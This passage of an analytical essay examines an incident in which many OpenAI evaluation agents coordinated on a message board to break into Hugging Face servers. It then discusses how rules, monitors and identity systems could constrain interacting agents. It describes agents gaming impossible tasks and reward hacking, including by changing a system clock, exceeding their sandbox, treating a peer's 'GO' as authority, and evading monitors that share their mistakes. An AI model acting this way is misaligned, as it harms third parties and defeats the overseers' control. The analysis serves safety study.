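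The agents were also very willing to do what other agents asked. During the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and METR found that over 90% of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Coordinators also looked for agents that had little time left and persuaded some to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information.

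OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and continued, although the second agent had no authority to give it. In a team of subagents, an agent should usually carry out another agent's instructions. Training that rewards this may not teach an agent to check whether the agent giving the order is in charge.

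Some agents read the board, decided that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left. Others objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. These agents were in much the same environment as the agents that attacked, so the missing controls didn't make an attack inevitable for any individual agent. METR's figure of 90% covers only agents that were active on the board. Because some objectors left, it may overstate how readily an average agent would join.

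Only about 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One of them repeated an attack on a Hugging Face server that an agent running on the research model had developed. The Sol agents' involvement might suggest that any capable model would have behaved the same way, but their small share could mean that Sol had better dispositions. It could also mean that OpenAI launched fewer Sol agents or gave them less time.

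### Tasks that nobody had solved

The test contained a specification fault. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of ExploitGym's 898, that none of its models had ever answered correctly. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as any other task.

Some of the 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had failed to solve may be very hard rather than impossible, and a better model could solve them. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the programs, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit through the intended weakness. That is more than 198, so the models had probably solved some of these tasks by finding the flag in another way, which OpenAI's grader would have counted as correct.

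Impossible tasks are still very strongly connected with the attack. The agent that started the main message board worked for hours, concluded that the weakness in its task couldn't reveal the flag, and then posted a request for ideas. METR thinks impossible tasks drive agents to search widely for ways to cheat. In ExploitGym, this search also tends to lead agents to the software store, because they try to download other versions of the program they are attacking.

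However, an impossible task doesn't make an agent attack a company. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and divided them evenly among the tasks, about 4,400 would have had one of the 198 unsolved tasks. Even if all 1,200 agents on the message board came from this group, nearly three quarters of the group never used the board, and many of those agents presumably just failed their tasks.

The agents' behavior depended partly on how long they had to reason. OpenAI gave some agents far more time than its public products allow, and those with more time were more likely to end up on the message board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent. Persistence is valuable on a hard task that has a solution, but an agent that never gives up on an impossible task will run out of legitimate things to try.

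### The hundredfold reduction

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model taking ExploitGym tries to compromise systems outside its task. OpenAI reports that the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the harness and system prompt that customers get. On the face of it, this is the best evidence in the investigation for the governance explanation, because OpenAI apparently didn't need to retrain anything.

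But the system prompt isn't enforcement. OpenAI says its prompts for Codex, its coding agent, encourage models to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The harness may also have restricted what the agents could do, which would be enforcement. OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness at the same time, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. Papadopoulos and colleagues made agents almost immune to strange ideas with a short written warning, so the prompt could account for most of the effect.

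It is also unclear exactly what OpenAI tested. The technical report attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model on 25 July, so the test may have used a different one. Many of these agents abandoned their scruples when hundreds of others were urging them on, and an agent tested by itself doesn't face that pressure.

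A hundredfold reduction might not have been enough either. It would have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less, since METR found that the group did things no single agent of similar ability could have done. But one agent started the main message board, and another found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

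OpenAI's claims about its monitors are more relevant to enforcement. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. It also says the monitors it now uses on chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But both claims are made in hindsight, and an alert only helps if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, somebody received an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff to pause a run after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

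### How the causes fed each other

The gap in OpenAI's controls gave badly trained agents an opportunity in July, and it had probably also contributed to the flaw in their training. While OpenAI was training the main model in May and June, agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the software store. Agents that should have been stuck could sometimes get help or find an answer online. If they earned a reward this way, training made the behaviour more common.

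Broken tasks contributed at the same stage. The agent that left the first note on 12 May needed a file it had no legitimate way to get. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website did not let it set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Such tasks taught agents to look for ways around the rules, and a later test with the same specification fault gave them a reason to use what they had learned.

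This makes it much harder to apply the experiment with four versions of the server job. In that experiment, the company could install a lock without affecting the agents' training. A lock on OpenAI's store in May would have kept agents from communicating and also changed what they were learning. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train one model with the store locked and another with it open, then test each model under both conditions.

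The governance gap came first, but that doesn't show it was the real cause. The agents had to try the store before learning that it was useful, and they may have tried it because of earlier training with the collaboration tool. The agent that copied the original software and the one that changed the time on a post also earned their rewards in other ways. Locking the store would have removed some of the lessons in cheating, probably including the most important ones for this attack, but not all of them.

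### Which single change would have prevented it?

The best candidate is to cut the sandboxes off from the software store and anything else with a route to the internet. OpenAI did roughly this after the attack, first blocking the agents' access to the store and then removing it from that environment. If the agents had been unable to reach Hugging Face, they couldn't have attacked it, however they were trained. OpenAI would have had to install any necessary software in advance, which would have been inconvenient, but the attack was much worse. The main doubt is whether the isolation would have held, since these agents repeatedly found previously unknown weaknesses.

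Stopping the test on 27 June might also have prevented the attack, but only if OpenAI had found out what was happening before restarting it. OpenAI did stop testing in early July and fixed the problems it had noticed, but it had a worse one within a week.

Removing the 198 unsolved tasks would probably have prevented this attack, because they dominated the message board. But it wouldn't have changed what the model had learned, so another broken task could have set off a similar attack. OpenAI admits it can't ensure every task in its large training runs has a legitimate solution.

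Better training is harder to judge because nobody has tried it on this model. Some agents refused to take part, so the model could behave well, but OpenAI was running so many agents that it would have needed them to behave well almost every time. If one agent in 1,000 had still looked for a way out, 20,000 agents would have included 20 that did. Training could also have made the remaining agents ignore requests from strangers, which would have left those 20 with no other agents to recruit. OpenAI is now building this kind of training, along with graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely.

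The AI as Normal Technology essay seems right that enforcement was the more reliable repair for this attack, but that may not remain so. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that as models become more capable, better infrastructure and safeguards won't be enough, and developers will have to fix how they train models, which he says nobody knows how to do. The failed repair in July gives his argument some support, because the agents found new routes very quickly. But the training he calls for doesn't exist yet, and until it does, safeguards are the only repair a company can install.

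### Other developers' models

A mistake peculiar to OpenAI's training can't account for all such cases, because other developers' models have behaved similarly. The UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned coordination by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in August 2026. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both announced in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

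These cases don't rule out training in general. Developers use similar methods and all want models that persist and work well with others, so they may be creating similar habits. Mythos 5's agents nearly always made peace on Anthropic's server, and an agent that is good at finding common ground may also be quicker to cooperate when it shouldn't. The governance explanation fits these cases about equally well, because in each one something let the agents do what their developer or tester hadn't permitted.

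### What outsiders couldn't check

METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover training, so most of the evidence about it comes from OpenAI alone. The researchers also had no mandate to examine the message boards that agents used during training in May or the activity inside OpenAI's network after 13 July. They couldn't investigate whether the attack was part of a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

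One researcher said that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests. METR repeats the suggestion but was not able to test it. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also removed some details from METR's report about how it had trained and used the main model. Those details are among the ones an outsider would most want when deciding how much of the attack to blame on training. METR says its report notes any other redactions important to its conclusions.

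In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the attack mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the attack to models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This is the training explanation, including the specification fault, although OpenAI's August reports had also blamed missing safeguards and slow responses. Cools worried that blaming the AI would deflect criticism from the company, but this account hardly does that, since OpenAI trained the models, chose the tasks and ran the sandboxes.

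## Where does enforcement between agents fall short?

Nobody can yet train agents to behave well every time, so a company might hope that an enforcement layer will make up for poor training. A quota in the five-agent fishery, such as 10 tonnes a month for each agent, is a fair test of that hope because it is about as simple as a rule between agents can be. To enforce it, somebody has to state the rule precisely, observe the catches, identify the agent that broke it and that agent's owner, and impose a consequence that changes behaviour. All the parties also have to accept the enforcer's authority.

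### Stating the rule

The rule "10 tonnes per agent" can fail even when every agent obeys it. An owner that starts a second agent gets a second quota, so the limit should probably apply to owners. The rule also works only while the stock refills to 100 tonnes. If disease cuts the stock to 80 tonnes and the five agents still take 10 each, they leave 30, which grows to 60. The next month they leave 10, which grows to 20, and in the third month they empty the fishery. A quota of one tenth of the stock per agent would work better. The agents would take 40 of the 80 tonnes, and the other 40 would grow back to 80.

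Separate companies also have to agree on what the terms in their agents' messages mean. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues point out that two companies can interpret a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" differently even when their agents use the same message format. They recommend a shared vocabulary, as well as automatic limits that apply when total use gets too high, with secret trigger levels so that agents can't game them. But an agent can't plan to respect a limit it doesn't know, so it would make sense to publish the quota and keep only the emergency limit secret.

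Whoever writes a rule is responsible for its gaps, but the damage depends on the agents. Agents that noticed the stock falling and asked for a lower quota could operate under a bad rule for a long time. Agents that assume anything not forbidden is allowed would need a rule for every situation, and people use agents partly because nobody can list every situation in advance.

### Counting the catch

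A simple program can count a fishery's catch if every fish has to pass through one gate. Reid and colleagues describe a similar digital case, in which a team of agents uses up a shared daily pool of credits for an online service well before the pool refills. Because the service handles every request, it could keep an exact count and refuse any request over an agent's quota. Like removing write access on the server, this works however the agents were trained.

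Many rules concern things that are harder to count. To enforce a rule against misleading a supplier, somebody has to read and judge the messages, and agents can write far more than people can read. Reid and colleagues warn that human reviewers come to trust automated output too readily, tire of approving requests and eventually lose the skill to judge them. Their remedies include capping each reviewer's workload, slowing the agents down when the queue exceeds that cap, and adding known errors to the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. These measures are sensible, but a company loses much of the benefit of using agents if it slows them to human speed.

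### When the monitor is also a model

Companies use language models to monitor other models, but the monitor may make the same mistakes as the agents. Suppose an agent misjudges 10% of unusual cases and so does its monitor. If their mistakes are independent, both misjudge the same case 1% of the time. If the monitor shares half of the agent's mistakes, that rises to 5%.

Real models probably don't make mistakes independently. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two of the models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random mistakes would coincide only a third of the time. This is a good reason not to treat a second model as an independent check, although the figure doesn't measure how often a monitor misses an agent's violation.

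Using models from different developers should help but isn't a complete answer. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude Sonnet agent looked for the list, didn't find it and created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. None of these agents was assigned to monitor the others, so a dedicated monitor might have done better, and a short program that checked whether the file contained any names would have.

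A model monitor also makes enforcement depend on training again, because training determines what it detects and whose claims it accepts. Monitors that read agents' reasoning work only while agents reason in language that people or other models can follow, which Reid and colleagues call "somewhat fortuitous". If developers train models to reason more efficiently, the text may become harder to read, and a customer's monitor could stop working even if the customer changed nothing.

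### Finding the agent and its owner

A camera at the dock might show that an agent took 12 tonnes, but not who should pay the fine. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to road traffic, where number plates and a registry connect cars to drivers. They propose identity binding, which verifies a person or company and links them to an agent or its actions. They also propose a separate agent ID for each running copy of an agent, because copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently.

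A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and reveal it after a violation, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues explain that ordinary logins aren't enough, because a login for one service doesn't link an agent's activity there to its activity elsewhere, or link the agent to the helpers it starts. If each agent had a quota of 10 tonnes and helpers weren't linked to the agent that started them, an agent with three helpers could take 40 tonnes.

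On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per owner, according to Reid and colleagues. At that ratio, a monthly quota of 10 tonnes per agent would allow the average owner 880 tonnes from a fishery that holds 100.

Several parts of an identity system now exist as standards. Reid and colleagues consider two of them mature: decentralised identifiers, which don't need a central registry, and verifiable credentials, which let others check a claim about an agent cryptographically. Inside one organisation, the usual systems for managing accounts and permissions can link each agent to a responsible person. Some payment networks can also identify agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks involved see that an agent made a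 purchase.

The main gap is that agents have no credential issuer that nearly everyone trusts. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt began issuing free security certificates automatically. Credentials are also hard to withdraw, because no central provider stays in touch with everyone who might check them. Credentials that expire quickly reduce the problem but don't suit agents that run for months.

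*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace unregistered agents. An authority puts a distinctive marker in text that the agent reads, and the company supplying the agent searches for the marker. This worked almost perfectly in tests where nobody was trying to avoid detection. But it needs a supplier that will cooperate, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer may have no such supplier.

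Certificates about an agent's behaviour are harder to trust than certificates of ownership. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. A 2009 study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't. Certifiers of agents could fail in the same way, and it may be impossible to verify that an agent will never break a safety rule.

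A quota does make one part of attribution easier. Reid and colleagues note that some harms have no decisive cause, because they come from many actions that were each reasonable. Nobody can say which tonne emptied a fishery, for example, but under a 10-tonne quota, each agent that took more broke the rule, whether or not its extra catch caused the collapse.

Identifying an agent's owner may still not reveal the cause of a failure. If 50 companies' agents exceed their quotas in the same month because they run on the same badly trained model, an identity system will find the 50 owners but may miss the model's developer. A record of which model each agent uses would help.

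### Making a violation costly

An agent has no money of its own, so its owner has to pay any fine. A fine can work even if the agent doesn't care about it, because the owner can change the agent's instructions, reduce its permissions or use another model. If enough owners switch models, the developer has a reason to train its models differently. A penalty that depends on the agent's own response is less reliable, as Cahyono's results with three models showed.

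Fines fail when there is nobody to collect from. Suppose an owner plans to leave the fishery at the end of the month. The owner's agent could take all 100 tonnes, 90 more than its quota, and the owner could disappear before anyone sent a bill. A deposit would prevent this only if each owner put down more than the value of 90 tonnes, which is nine months of legal fishing, and few small owners could afford that. A gate that closes after 10 tonnes would prevent the overfishing without a deposit.

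Undoing the violation is sometimes an alternative. Chan and colleagues propose systems for reversing an agent's actions, which could restore a deleted file or cancel a payment. But once an agent has sent data or goods to another organisation, the agent's owner usually needs that organisation's help to get them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes infrastructure for agents as less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour.

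### Who has authority

How difficult enforcement is depends on who owns the agents. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations agree on rules or accept those of a platform. Open environments have no shared authority. The table applies these tiers to the quota.

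| What the quota needs | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precise rule | Management writes it. | An agreement sets the quota and defines its terms. | Each owner chooses which standards to follow. |
| Observation | The organisation can log every agent. | Each member logs its own agents, and somebody has to combine the records. | Nobody sees all the agents. |
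| Identification | Internal accounts link agents to staff. | A shared identity system links agents to members. | Many agents have no verifiable owner. |
| A consequence | Management removes permissions or shuts the agent down. | The platform suspends the agent, or the members go to arbitration. | Others can refuse to deal with the agent. |
| Authority | Management | The agreement or the platform's operator | None |

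A single organisation can put every control in the first column in place, so it has little excuse for leaving any out. But having the power to stop agents doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, as OpenAI's response to the alert on 27 June showed.

Several organisations can also manage well if they all accept a common framework. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow international rules. In their scheme, the framework would require members to limit their agents, while the shared platform would ration the resource and monitor the whole group. Members would also test their agents together, since none can inspect or reliably simulate the others' agents.

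An authority that all the parties to a rule accept may still serve only them. If the five owners agreed to keep fish scarce and expensive, they would probably welcome an inspector who enforced the agreement. As with the firms that divided a market, someone outside the group would have to make the owners install controls against collusion.

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to treat every unknown agent in an open environment as potentially hostile. An organisation can give its own agent few tools and a narrow task, which limits the harm but makes the agent less useful. Otherwise, the organisation depends a good deal on how its agent was trained to deal with strangers, and the results so far aren't encouraging. In a test based on the party game Werewolf, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In other experiments,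 adding one persuasive hostile agent to a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Reid and colleagues attribute this vulnerability partly to training that makes models cooperative.

An organisation can enter a tier without deliberately choosing to, contrary to the claim that it does so by choosing where to deploy its agents. A company may build a customer-service agent to talk to people, and then find that some customers send agents of their own. The company then has a multi-agent system in which it controls only its own agent.

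### Europe's rules on serious incidents

Governments could supply some of the missing authority. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission issued draft guidance on this in September 2025. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) reports that companies would have between 2 and 15 days to file a report, depending on the incident.

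Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the draft guidance assumes a single system is at fault and each incident is a single event. In the fishery, each provider might see only that its own agent had caught some fish and conclude that it had no incident to report. They want the guidance to cover harm from several systems interacting or from many small events adding up. They also want users, researchers and whistleblowers to be able to report incidents, because outsiders may notice a pattern that no provider can see.

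Reid and colleagues' best example is the German petrol market, where prices rose after sellers adopted pricing algorithms. They report that margins rose by roughly 36% where two or three stations competed, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. It would be hard to say which station's algorithm caused the increase. These algorithms were not language models, but a reporting rule would face the same difficulty with either.

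Some of their other examples are weaker. They cite a Russian network that fed propaganda into several AI models, and a cyberattack in which people divided the work into harmless-looking tasks for Claude. In both cases the harm built up over many steps, but identifiable people were behind it. These cases support the complaint about single events better than the complaint about single systems.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues criticised a draft, and a final version could meet their main objection fairly easily by stating that interactions between systems count. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, so that date may no longer hold. Even improved guidance would mainly help with observation and identification. A report that arrives two days after an incident can't stop it, but it may help prevent the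 next one if somebody compares reports from different companies.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore has addressed multi-agent systems more directly, though in guidance for organisations. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The updated framework adds systemic and multi-agent risks to the risks it covers. It warns that outcomes become less predictable as organisations deploy several agents that interact in complex ways.

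The framework describes agents working in sequence, under a supervising agent, or at the same time while handing tasks to one another. IMDA doesn't recommend one arrangement for every job, but it sees a safety benefit in dividing the work, because each agent can then have only the tools and permissions its task needs.

IMDA also asks organisations to define who is responsible for what, among their own staff and with outside suppliers. The update separates companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build applications on it. It adds system complexity and the use of third-party products to the factors organisations should consider when assessing risks. It also distinguishes structural and rule-based controls from those written as prompt instructions. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the update includes case studies of how companies handled multi-agent systems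 and other companies' agents.

This advice is useful for a company whose agents work as a team. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale, so it recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular checks that the approvals are still effective. But all three arrangements involve agents that somebody has set up to work together. The five fishing agents belong to rivals, and good practice inside each company wouldn't give them a common quota.

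### Institutions for people who aren't virtuous

Supporters of the governance explanation can fairly reply that human institutions face many of these difficulties too. A bank doesn't need every clerk to be honest if no clerk can both request and approve a payment. Speed cameras slow down drivers who don't care about safety. Elinor Ostrom found that communities can sustain shared resources such as fisheries through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increase with repeated violations.

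Reid and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say organisations can extend familiar practices to agents, such as limiting permissions, separating duties and keeping audit trails. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison with traffic, but they treat driver training and traffic lights as complementary, and most countries require both.

Separating duties works less well when the agents are copies of one model, because copies that see the same information may approve the same bad payment. Similarly, a model that monitors an agent may share its mistakes. The bank can reduce this risk by using a different model or a person for the second approval. But retraining the model once can correct every copy, while an employer has no way to correct all its staff at once.

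Market operators can partly manage the speed at which agents act. In the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading played a part, American shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value. Stock exchanges use automatic trading halts to limit such falls, and Reid and colleagues suggest similar halts, or compulsory delays, for markets full of agents. These measures work when one operator controls the market. No single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone's business.

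Agents' lack of assets is less of a problem if owners pay for the harm their agents cause, as employers often do for their staff. Insurance could cover owners with little money, although Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that some insurers, including AIG, want to exclude AI liabilities caused by systemic risks. Reputation could also belong to the owner, so that restarting an agent under a new name wouldn't erase its record. All of this requires a reliable link between agent and owner, which open environments lack.

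Human enforcement also relies on most people obeying most rules without it. Suppose 1,000 agents share a much larger fishery, breaking a rule gains an agent 1 tonne, and an inspector can investigate 10 violations a month. If 1% of the agents break the rule, the inspector can investigate every violation, and a fine of just over 1 tonne is enough to make violations unprofitable. If 20% break it, the inspector catches one in 20, and the fine has to exceed 20 tonnes. If all 1,000 agents run on the same flawed model, they may all break the rule in the same month. The inspector then catches one in 100, so the fine has to exceed 100 tonnes, or ten months' quota, which many owners couldn't pay.

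Better training would therefore make the inspector's job much easier, even if it left some agents dishonest. A counter at the dock doesn't depend on better training, because it can turn away 1,000 agents as easily as 10. But it can't detect whether an agent lied to a buyer about where the fish came from, so the fishery would still need the inspector to enforce rules of that kind.
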